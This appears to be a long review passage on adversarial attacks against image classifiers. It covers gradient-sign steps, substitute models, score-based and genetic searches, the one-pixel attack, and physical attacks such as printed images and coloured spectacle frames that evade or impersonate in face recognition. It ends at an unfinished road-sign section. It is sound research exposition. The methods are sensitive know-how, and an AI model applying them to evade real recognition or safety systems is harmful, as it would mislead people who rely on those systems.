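# Search-based, decision-based, drop-based and physical-world adversarial attacks on neural networks

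## Adversarial attacks and what the four names describe

An adversarial attack alters an input to a machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong answer, though a person can usually still recognize the original content. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the change a perturbation. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images. Christian Szegedy and colleagues were among the first to report the problem in such networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They suspected that adversarial examples lie close to virtually every test image.

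Early attackers had a copy of the network and used it to calculate the perturbation. Search-based, decision-based, drop-based and physical-world attacks are four families that mostly developed separately from that method.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072, because each pixel has three colour values. The network passes the list through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions and outputs a confidence score for each class. In most systems these scores add up to one. The label is the class with the highest score. If every possible image is a point in space, the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes, and a typical adversarial example lies just across that surface from an image that the network classifies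 correctly.

Engineers train a network by reducing its loss, a measure of error that stays near zero while the correct class has a score near one and grows as that score falls. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss rises when one quantity increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Training uses backpropagation to compute the slopes for the network's weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and use backpropagation to compute a slope for each pixel value in the input instead. Adjusting the pixels to raise the loss makes the network's answer worse.

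### One step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $J$ the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker then clips any value outside the valid range.

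For example, suppose a classifier with three inputs computes $z = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$ and labels the input "cat" when $z$ is positive and "dog" when $z$ is negative. For the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.2), $z$ is 0.5, which the usual logistic function converts to a confidence of 0.62 in "cat". If "cat" is correct, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that confidence, is 0.47, and its slopes for the three inputs are −0.76, 1.13 and −0.38. The attacker therefore increases the loss by lowering $x_1$, raising $x_2$ and lowering $x_3$, each by $\epsilon = 0.1$. The input becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and $z$ becomes 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.1. The confidence in "cat" drops to 0.475, the loss rises to 0.74, and the label changes to "dog".

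No input moved by more than 0.1, yet $z$ fell by 0.6 because all three changes lowered it. Random changes of the same size seldom all lower $z$. Of the eight ways to move each input up or down by 0.1, only this one flips the label. The next best lowers $z$ by 0.4, which is too little.

The effect grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if a linear classifier has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the step shifts its output by $\epsilon m n$, while each input still changes by at most $\epsilon$. With 784 inputs and the same average weight of 2, changing each input by less than 0.0004 shifts the output by 0.6. The number of up-or-down patterns also grows, from 8 to $2^{784}$, so an attacker without the gradient cannot try them all.

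For a linear classifier, no other perturbation within the same limit does more damage than this step. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and with $\epsilon = 0.25$, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the step only approximates the most damaging perturbation, but it was nearly as effective. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, changed how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, classified a photograph of a panda.

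Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Later measurements count against that explanation. A network built from piecewise-linear parts is linear only within small regions, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the network's output bends more often along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The three-input example therefore explains how the step works but not why deep networks are so easy to fool.

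### Measuring a perturbation

Attackers usually keep the perturbation small, as measured by a norm. The ℓ0 norm counts how many values changed, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed inputs, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. The choice of norm matters because it can change which perturbation counts as smallest. The three perturbations below all take the three-input classifier from $z = 0.5$ to $z = -0.1$, and each is the smallest under a different norm.

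| Change to $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | 3 | 0.173 | 0.100 |
| 0, +0.2, 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| −0.086, +0.129, −0.043 | 3 | 0.160 | 0.129 |

The gradient-sign step suits an ℓ∞ limit. For small colour images, researchers often set that limit at 0.031, or 8 of the 256 brightness levels.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular one, so the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising it for the correct one. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed within the stated limits. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, preferred targeted attacks for testing on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with many similar classes, because mistaking a German shepherd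 for a Doberman is not a very meaningful mistake. A defender, however, has to show that even untargeted attacks fail.

### What an outsider could do in 2016

Everything so far assumes white-box access, where the attacker knows the network's structure and weights. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and each input with its output counts as one query. Some services return confidence scores, while others return only the label, which carries far less information. In the three-input example, $z$ could fall from 0.5 to 0.1 without changing the label, so an attacker who sees only labels would not detect the drop.

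In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) proposed that an attacker without access to a model's internals, which gradient-based attacks require, could train a substitute model and attack that instead. Their main target was a handwritten-digit classifier that MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, had trained for them automatically without revealing the model. They had MetaMind label 150 digit images and trained their own network on the answers. Then they shifted each image in the direction in which the substitute's output was changing, sent the new images off for labels and trained again. After six rounds the substitute classified 81.20% of test digits correctly, compared with the target's 94.97%, but its decision boundaries were close enough for the attack to work. They used the substitute's gradients to alter images with the gradient-sign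 step at $\epsilon = 0.3$, and MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the results. When they started instead from 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, it misclassified 78.72%.

This is a transfer attack, in which an adversarial example made on the attacker's own model also fools someone else's. The same method, with 800 queries to train a simpler substitute model, produced misclassification rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, but Papernot and colleagues used only the labels, to stay within the rules they had set.

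The method's weak point was that the example might not transfer. All three commercial models read handwritten digits, and the digits in one class look much alike. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, objected that nobody had shown the method to work on more varied photographs, and said attackers had to retreat to "cumbersome substitute models". Attacks that worked directly from labels had existed since 2004, but only against linear classifiers and others with similarly simple boundaries. The 2023 survey by Wang, Sun and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks*, describes a later comparison of eighteen image classifiers in which most adversarial examples transferred only between similar models, and targeted ones transferred less well than untargeted ones.

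### Hiding the gradient, and training against attacks

A defender might try to remove the gradients that attackers need, a strategy Papernot and colleagues named gradient masking. They showed why it fails by testing defensive distillation, a training method that flattens the loss around the training images. Distillation stopped the gradient-sign step when they ran the attack directly on the protected network. Examples made on an unprotected substitute still fooled the protected network, because distillation had removed the slopes leading to the wrong answers without removing the wrong answers themselves.

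Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on masked or otherwise unusable gradients. They broke six of these completely and one in part. They also listed signs that a defence's gradients are probably misleading. One is that black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, even though a black-box attacker has less information. Another is that random sampling finds adversarial examples when a gradient-based attack finds none. Defenders can therefore use attacks that need no gradient to check results that look too good.

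Adversarial training has held up better as a defence. The trainer makes adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut the maxout network's error rate on gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size cut it only to 86.2%, because random changes mostly cancel out, as the three-input example shows.

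Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restated the idea as a contest between an attacker and a trainer:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner part finds the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the limit, and the outer part finds weights that keep the average loss low under these perturbations. In practice, the inner part uses projected gradient descent, which takes small gradient-sign steps and returns to the permitted range after each one. Athalye and colleagues found no masking in this defence. Under their attack, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, the network still classified 47% of small colour images correctly.

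The protection from adversarial training depends on the kind and size of perturbation used. In tests by Papernot and colleagues, a network trained at $\epsilon = 0.3$ misclassified only 1.31% of adversarial examples of that size made with a substitute model, but 10.30% when the attacker raised $\epsilon$ to 0.4. Athalye and colleagues report that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other measures of perturbation size. This gap is serious for attacks that delete detail or put a sticker on a road sign, because neither kind of change has to stay within an ℓ∞ limit.

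### Four names, four questions

In their survey, Wang and colleagues sort attacks by how they work. One group follows gradients. Another solves an explicit optimisation problem, such as finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label. A third, which they call gradient-free or heuristic, includes search-based, decision-based and drop-based methods. The survey has a separate part on adversarial patches, its main example of physical-world attacks. These patches are conspicuous patterns that an attacker can print and place in a scene.

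The four names describe different aspects of an attack, and every real attack can be described in terms of all four, so the categories overlap. In a search-based attack, the attacker finds the change by proposing candidates, testing them and keeping the best. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the model's final label, unlike in a score-based attack. A drop-based attack removes information from the input instead of adding noise. In a physical-world attack, the change reaches the model through a camera or another sensor.

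| Attack | How the attacker finds the change | Feedback or access | What happens to the input | Route to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | one gradient step | full access | every pixel shifts slightly | image file |
| Greedy local search | search | confidence scores | a few pixels change | image file |
| Boundary Attack | random search | label only | a large perturbation shrinks | image file |
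| AdvDrop | repeated gradient steps | full access | fine detail disappears | image file |
| AdvLB | greedy search | outputs only | a beam of light appears | laser and camera |

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues is both search-based and decision-based. It takes random steps towards the original image and keeps those that leave the label wrong. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) correctly places it in a random-search branch of the decision-based family. Greedy local search is also a search, and *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) correctly lists it as score-based, since the attacker keeps whichever altered image most reduces the score of the original label.

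The survey's entries overlap in the same way. *Adversarial Laser Beam* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2021) appears in the table of gradient-free methods as a greedy search, and Wang and colleagues cite it again as a patch attack, although the attack involves no patch. They also list an attack on object trackers as decision-based. Object trackers are programs that follow an object through a video by drawing a box around it, and the attack uses a numerical score for the overlap between boxes in the current and earlier frames, which provides much more information than a label alone.

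The survey wrongly lists *AdvDrop* (2021) as gradient-free. In this attack, Duan, Chen and colleagues remove fine detail from an image by rounding it more coarsely, and they decide where to round by backpropagating through the target network and stepping along the sign of the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same step, but on pixels instead of a table of rounding intervals. An attack can delete information with or without gradients; without them, an attacker could delete some detail, look at the label and try again. An attack on image-search systems that the survey also lists as gradient-free must follow gradients too, because it uses a smoother activation function to keep them from vanishing.

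*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, avoids much of this trouble by treating the attacker's knowledge, the mechanism, the objective and the setting as separate ways to classify the same attack.

The mixture of names also makes published numbers hard to compare. An $\epsilon$ of 20 in AdvDrop limits the rounding table and has no fixed equivalent in brightness levels, so Duan and colleagues compared their images with those of other attacks using a measure of perceptual similarity. Patch attacks don't try to make the change invisible. A 90% success rate for an attacker who reads confidence scores is also not equivalent to the same rate for one who sees only labels, even when both start from the same photograph and stop at the same distance from it.

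## 2016–2018: searching for pixels that change the answer

An attacker who sees confidence scores can tell whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. The three-input classifier from the previous section has a confidence of 0.62 in "cat" for the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.2). Suppose an attacker who doesn't know the weights tries three separate changes of 0.1. Lowering $x_1$ reduces the confidence to 0.57, raising $x_2$ reduces it to 0.55, and lowering $x_3$ reduces it to 0.60. The label stays "cat" each time, but the attacker can see that raising $x_2$ works best, and raising it by another 0.1 changes the label to "dog".

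This ranking uses only the network's outputs for a set of trial images, so it needs neither a gradient nor the weights that backpropagation requires to compute one. It also works when the system contains a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Each trial takes one query.

### A greedy search over pixels

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, began with a test that didn't need scores. They picked a pixel at random, gave it an extreme value and checked whether the label changed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, almost 80% of the pixels they tried changed the label at the strongest setting. But that setting pushed the pixel far beyond the values a real image can hold, so we can infer little about real attacks from the figure.

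Their second method, a greedy local search, keeps every value valid. It works in rounds:

1. The attacker picks 10% of the pixels at random.
2. For each of these pixels, the attacker makes a copy of the image in which only that pixel has an extreme value, sends the copy to the network and notes the confidence in the correct class.
3. The attacker ranks the copies and selects the five pixels that lowered this confidence most.
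4. In the working image, the attacker multiplies the values of those five pixels by 1.5. A value that would leave the valid range wraps around to the other end. On a scale from −1 to 1, for example, 0.8 becomes 1.2 and then −0.8.
5. If the label is still correct, the attacker starts another round, this time testing the pixels in ten-pixel-wide squares around the five just changed.

The search stops after 150 rounds, so it changes at most 750 pixels. On a 224-by-224 image, the first round takes about 5,000 queries and each later round at most about 500, so a full run could take nearly 80,000. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan noted that the squares overlap, which keeps the actual number lower, but they reported seconds per image instead of queries.

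On CIFAR-10, the search raised one network's error rate from 11.65% to 97.63% while changing about 38 of the 1,024 pixels in an average image. Results on larger images varied. On ImageNet photographs, changing about 216 of 50,176 pixels raised one network's error rate from 58.27% to 93.59%, which means the search fooled it on about 85% of the images it had classified correctly. That share was about 48% for a more accurate network and about 40% for a network trained on STL-10, whose images measure 96 by 96 pixels.

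The search often beat the fast gradient sign method, but that comparison is weak. On some networks the gradient method produced no adversarial images, and on one handwritten-digit network it raised the error rate only from 0.33% to 1.65%. Goodfellow and colleagues had done far better on handwritten digits with the same method, although they used a different network and pixel scale. The poor results here are therefore more likely due to unusable gradients or a badly chosen step size.

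The search recovers some of the information in a gradient. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan ranked pixels by the size of their true gradients and found that the top 10% included more than 23% of the pixels their search had chosen, compared with about 10% for a random choice. Adversarial training on the altered images improved resistance to new attacks of the same kind by only 1–2%.

### One pixel, by differential evolution

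In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a single pixel but let it take any colour. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 pixels, each of which can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are roughly 17 billion possible changes. Su and colleagues searched these using differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and builds new ones from the differences between old ones.

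Each candidate is a list of five numbers: two for the pixel's position and three for its red, green and blue values. A new candidate $v$ combines three existing ones, $a$, $b$ and $c$, chosen at random:

$$v = a + F\,(b - c), \qquad F = 0.5$$

(Su and colleagues print a plus sign inside the brackets. This looks like a misprint, since they describe the formula as the usual one.)

The table below shows an example of one generation with four candidates, using invented scores. The network labels the original image "cat", and the attacker wants to lower the score for that label.

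| | Old candidate | "Cat" score | New candidate | "Cat" score | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 20, 200, 40, 60) | 0.82 | C + ½(D − B) = (17, 14, 45, 135, 175) | 0.86 | old |
| B | (18, 12, 120, 100, 30) | 0.74 | D + ½(A − C) = (22, 10, 160, 40, 185) | 0.69 | new |
| C | (14, 16, 60, 140, 90) | 0.90 | A + ½(D − B) = (13, 18, 185, 35, 145) | 0.77 | new |
| D | (24, 8, 90, 90, 200) | 0.71 | A + ½(B − C) = (12, 18, 230, 20, 30) | 0.44 | new |

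In the last row, B − C is (4, −4, 60, −40, −60). Half of that is (2, −2, 30, −20, −30), and adding it to A gives a reddish pixel at position (12, 18). If the network gives that image 0.50 for "dog", the attack has succeeded. Otherwise the four survivors produce the next generation.

Each new candidate competes only with the old one in its own row. The new candidate in row A loses with 0.86, although it would have beaten the old candidate in row C. This rule keeps the population varied, so the search is less likely to settle too early on one part of the image. The steps also shorten automatically as the candidates move closer together.

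Su and colleagues ran each attack with 400 candidates for up to 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, they ran a separate targeted attack on each image for each of the nine wrong classes, trying to raise that class's score, and counted the image as fooled if any of the nine attacks worked. On ImageNet, they ran one attack per image and tried to lower the correct class's score.

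| Images | Networks | Images fooled by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle version of CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | three, 500 images each | 63.5–72.9% |
| Original CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | three, 500 images each | 22.6–35.2% |
| ImageNet, 227 × 227 | AlexNet, 150 images | 16.04% |

The average cost was 12,400 to 20,000 queries on the Kaggle images and 25,600 on ImageNet.

### What a single pixel proves

The highest success rates come from the Kaggle images, which are the least suitable for testing the attack. Some are blurred, rotated or noisy, and Su and colleagues included some that the networks already misclassified. When they used only correctly classified images from the original CIFAR-10, success fell by roughly half or more. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a follow-up with the same search settings, also counts only attacks on correctly classified images. Targeted attacks, which must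 produce a wrong label chosen in advance, were much harder and succeeded 3.6–6.0% of the time on the original images.

The lower figure on ImageNet is hard to interpret because several things changed at once. Two changes made the attack harder. One pixel is 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image but 0.002% of a 227-by-227 one, and Su and colleagues kept the same query budget although there were fifty times as many positions to search. On the other hand, AlexNet classified only 57.26% of images correctly before the attack, and with 1,000 classes, a wrong label can rank first with a low score. The wrong labels that ranked first had an average confidence of only 22.91%.

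A failed search also doesn't prove that no vulnerable pixel exists, so the one-pixel success rates are lower bounds. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025) compares differential evolution with a method that turns the network's calculations into constraints and uses a solver to look for a pixel change that satisfies them. Each method had 15 minutes per image. Differential evolution succeeded on 75 of 500 combinations of network and image, and the solver-guided search succeeded on 300. On three small transformers, a newer type of network, differential evolution succeeded on only 4 to 9 images in 100, while the solver-guided search succeeded on 40 to 54.

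Su and colleagues argued that their result weakens Goodfellow's explanation, in which many tiny changes add up to a large effect. The result shows that an attacker need not spread the change over many pixels. But the change to the one pixel is large, averaging 123 of the 255 brightness steps in each colour channel on one CIFAR-10 network. That is an ℓ2 distance of about 0.84 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. A gradient-sign step at the common limit of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image about 1.74, or about twice as far.

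How much differential evolution contributed is also uncertain. It fooled one Kaggle-trained network on 68.71% of images, compared with 49.70% for random pixel changes, and another on 63.53%, compared with 15.57%. But Su and colleagues describe the random search both as having 100 tries per image and as having the same 80,000 evaluations as differential evolution. If it had only 100 tries, much of the gap could come from that difference.

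Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*. They describe the weakness as more pronounced in low-resolution images, where each pixel carries more information, and criticise the field for relying too much on toy benchmarks. Their claim that changing one pixel "can reliably induce high-confidence misclassification" is too strong for Su's results on clean or large images.

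### Rebuilding the gradient from scores

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used confidence scores to estimate the gradient itself. For each input value $x_i$, they raised it slightly, lowered it slightly and compared the losses:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}, \qquad h = 0.0001$$

Here $f$ is a loss calculated from the scores, and $e_i$ is a list of zeros with a one in position $i$, so only one input value changes. In the three-input example, raising $x_2$ from 0.3 to 0.3001 gives a loss of 0.474190, and lowering it to 0.2999 gives 0.473964. Dividing the difference, 0.000226, by 0.0002 gives a slope of 1.13, the same as backpropagation gave.

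Each slope takes two queries. The three-input classifier needs six for a complete gradient, and a CIFAR-10 image needs 6,144. Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each:

$$299 \times 299 \times 3 \times 2 = 536{,}406 \text{ queries}$$

Even at a hundredth of a second per query, estimating the gradient for one step this way would take about an hour and a half, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. An attacker who has the weights can use backpropagation to compute all 268,203 slopes in one forward and one backward pass.

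Chen and colleagues estimated slopes for 128 randomly chosen values at a time and adjusted only those, so they never computed the full gradient. For large images, they worked on a noise image of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to fit the photograph, which reduced the number of values from 268,203 to 3,072. In harder cases, they increased the noise image's resolution during the attack and concentrated on regions where the pixels had already changed most.

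On CIFAR-10, ZOO fooled the network on every image in untargeted attacks and succeeded in 96.8% of targeted ones. Its perturbations were nearly as small as those from a strong white-box attack, with an average ℓ2 distance of 0.20 against 0.18. On ImageNet, ZOO fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 images, using at most 384,000 queries per image, fewer than it would take to estimate one full gradient. Targeted attacks needed far more queries. Chen and colleagues chose one difficult photograph of a bagel and got the network to label it "grand piano" after about 3.9 million queries.

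### A genetic algorithm

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, went back to ranking whole images, but let every pixel change slightly. Their attack starts with six copies of the image, each with different random noise within an ℓ∞ limit. It then scores each copy $x$ by its fitness for the target class $t$:

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \log f_t(x) - \log \sum_{c \neq t} f_c(x)$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$. The fitness is about −2.2 when the target's score is 0.1 and reaches zero at 0.5. The fittest copy passes unchanged into the next generation. To make each of the other five, the algorithm selects two parents, favouring fitter ones, and takes each pixel value from one parent or the other, a step called crossover. A mutation step then adds random noise to about 5% of the values, and the algorithm clips any value outside the limit. Each generation uses six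 queries, so the median successful attack on CIFAR-10, at 804 queries, took 134 generations.

For ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues also used a coarser noise image and reduced the mutations whenever progress stalled. Together these changes cut the median number of queries from 97,493 to 11,081. All the attacks compared were targeted, and the medians cover only the successful ones.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | ZOO success | ZOO median queries | GenAttack success | GenAttack median queries |
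|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 28 × 28, 0.30 | 98% | 2,118,222 | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, 0.05 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 | 96.5% | 804 |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299, 0.05 | 18% | 2,611,456 | 100% | 11,081 |

The comparison favours GenAttack, because ZOO minimises the ℓ2 distance while GenAttack only has to stay within the ℓ∞ limit. On CIFAR-10, that limit permits an ℓ2 distance of up to 2.77, while ZOO's targeted images in Chen's tests averaged about 0.40. The gap is also not evidence that avoiding gradients saves queries, because two newer attacks that estimated the gradient more efficiently, one of them by Ilyas and colleagues, needed 13,099 and 14,737 queries on ImageNet. Much of ZOO's query count therefore came from estimating slopes one coordinate at a time.

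Avoiding gradients did help against defences that hide them. Alzantot and colleagues tested networks that first reduced an image's colour depth or compressed it as a JPEG. On ImageNet, GenAttack succeeded on 95% and 89% of images, compared with 8% and 0% for ZOO. ZOO's shifts of 0.0001 usually disappear when the defence rounds the image, so both of its queries return the same score. GenAttack's larger changes can survive rounding, although Alzantot and colleagues tripled the ℓ∞ limit for the JPEG test. Another defence randomly dropped pixels and rebuilt the image, which made the scores noisy. GenAttack averaged the scores from 32 queries per candidate and still succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images, using a median of about 188,000 queries.

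### Attacks without a substitute

These searches showed that an outside attacker who can read a model's confidence scores does not need a substitute model. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches and gave the substitute the same architecture as the target, which should have helped it. The substitute attack's best targeted success rate on CIFAR-10 was 11.48%, compared with 96.8% for ZOO. In *Back in Black*, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) count it as an advance that score-based attackers need neither training data nor a second model, and report that later work focused on using fewer queries or less noise.

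Substitute models kept some advantages over score-based searches. The attack by Papernot and colleagues needed only labels, and once an attacker has trained a substitute, each new adversarial example requires no further queries to the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) demonstrates attacks between different types of model, including decision trees, so the substitute need not be the same type as the target. Score-based searches start again for every image, and the researchers who developed them tested them on networks they ran themselves, where queries were free and unlimited.

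Later researchers found ways to change fewer pixels, but not always with fewer queries. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced CornerSearch, which fooled a handwritten-digit network on 97.38% of images by changing 9.21 pixels on average. The greedy local search had changed 17.56 pixels and succeeded on 91.39%. But CornerSearch begins with eight queries per pixel, or about 400,000 for a 224-by-224 photograph.

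Random search removed most of that work. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used it to fool an ImageNet network on every image by changing 150 pixels, with an average of 171 queries, and on nearly every image by changing 50. Fifty pixels are 0.1% of an ImageNet image, the same share as one pixel in CIFAR-10. Sparse attacks can therefore work on large images too, although changing a single pixel is seldom enough.

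Substitute models have since come back into use as an aid to this kind of search. *GreedyPixel* (2025) describes an attack that queries the target to test pixels one by one, much as Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan did, but uses a substitute model to decide which pixels to try first.

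## 2016–2018: the first objects that fooled a camera

The attacks described so far alter an image file and give it directly to the network. A security camera or a car captures its own images, so an outside attacker can change only what is in front of the lens. The perturbation must still fool the network after it has been printed, placed in its surroundings and photographed.

A printer can reproduce only some of the colours a file can specify, and even those come out slightly different. Lighting brightens or darkens the whole object. As the camera moves, the object changes size and angle in the picture. A printed dot that fills one pixel may fill four when the camera is closer, or blend with its neighbours when the camera is further away. The background, which the attacker can't control, changes too.

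In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured how much printing and scanning distort a perturbation. They could fool a face-recognition network by changing each pixel on the face in an image file by an average of only 1.7 levels out of 255. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, about thirteen times as much. An error that large doesn't necessarily ruin an attack, because random changes mostly cancel out. But printing errors aren't entirely random, so researchers had to test whether the perturbation still worked after printing.

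### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested adversarial examples without adapting them to a camera. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception-v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages in normal indoor light with a hand-held phone pointed roughly straight at the page. A program used codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photo and cut out the images, which Inception-v3 then classified.

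They compared three attacks: a single gradient-sign step, many small gradient-sign steps, and many small steps towards the class with the lowest score. Each test used 102 images chosen at random. The table gives the results for an ℓ∞ limit of 16 brightness levels. The destruction rate is the share of successfully attacked images that the network classified correctly again from the photo. An attack succeeded if the network classified the image correctly before it and wrongly after it.

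| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Accuracy on photos of clean prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The attack that was most effective on digital images was the least effective once they were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. Their tests with simulated changes are consistent with this. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the gradient-sign and plain iterative examples, but blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the iterative ones. Smaller perturbations were also destroyed more often.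 The destruction rate for the gradient-sign step rose to 61.1% when each pixel could change by at most 2 intensity levels.

An attacker can choose which image to print, so Kurakin and colleagues also tested images that the network misclassified with at least 80% confidence before printing. With the gradient-sign step, the network misclassified about 95% of the photos of these printouts. Selecting for high confidence did not always help. With the plain iterative attack, it raised the destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that no longer fooled the network after being printed and photographed, from 40.4% to 60.0%.

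The printed images also fooled a phone app that used a different network. Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated this but did not measure how often it worked. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, notes that the prints seem to work only when they are directly in front of the camera, with little variation in distance, angle or light.

Even that may be optimistic for small perturbations. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a similar test with six ImageNet images and a newer phone. Printing destroyed the perturbations from standard gradient attacks, and the network classified the photos correctly. When the attack instead included the printer and camera, by calculating its loss from the network's outputs on photographed prints, accuracy fell to zero in many cases.

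### Spectacle frames

Sharif and colleagues had already accounted for some of these effects in 2016. They coloured only a pair of spectacle frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image, but let the colours change by any amount. A person can wear such frames without looking disguised.

To impersonate a person $t$, the wearer needs the frame colours $r$ that minimise

$$\sum_{x \in X} J(x + r,\, t) \;+\; \kappa_1\, TV(r) \;+\; \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

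The first term adds up the loss for the target's identity over a set $X$ of photos of the wearer, so that one pattern works across small changes in pose. At each step, Sharif and colleagues also moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees. The second term penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera may not record. The third is the non-printability score. For each pixel, it multiplies the distances between that pixel's colour and each of 30 colours the printer can produce, so the product is zero if the colour matches any of them. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set the weights of the two penalties.

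Calculating one pattern took up to about 4.4 hours on a laptop, and printing it cost about 22 cents. Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. On each network, every wearer tried to avoid recognition and to impersonate one randomly chosen person.

In five of the six tests of avoiding recognition, the networks misidentified at least 97% of the photos. The sixth wearer failed completely with the standard frames. He was the only glasses wearer among the people the researchers had photographed to train that network, so it may have associated glasses with him. Larger frames raised his success rate to 80%. Impersonation worked in 88–100% of photos in four tests and about 16% in the other two. Both of the weaker results fell to zero when matches below a confidence threshold were rejected, as they often are in security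 systems.

These results cover three people standing at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows. These conditions are close to those at an office entrance, but not to those on a street.

Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial face-recognition service that they had trained on the same ten people. It returned the three most likely names with confidence scores, so they could use a score-based search. Their method, particle swarm optimisation, started with 25 random colourings of the frames, called particles. In each round, every particle moved partly towards the best colouring it had reached so far and partly towards the best that any particle had reached. They scored a colouring by

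$$\text{target's rank} \times \frac{\text{top score}}{\text{target's score}}$$

and tried to make this number as small as possible. If the target ranks third with a score of 20 and the top name has 60, the result is 3 × 60/20 = 9. Moving up to second place, with 30 against 50, brings it down to 3.3. It reaches 1 when the target ranks first. If the target was not among the three names, the search had nothing to compare, so Sharif and colleagues first aimed for another person who was on the list.

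All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, averaging 25 to 134 queries, well within the free service's limit of 50,000 a month. But choosing among ten names is an easy task, and an average of 25 queries is only one per particle, so little searching was needed for that pair. Sharif and colleagues did not print these frames, so they tested the attack on the commercial service only with image files.

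### A sign seen from a moving car

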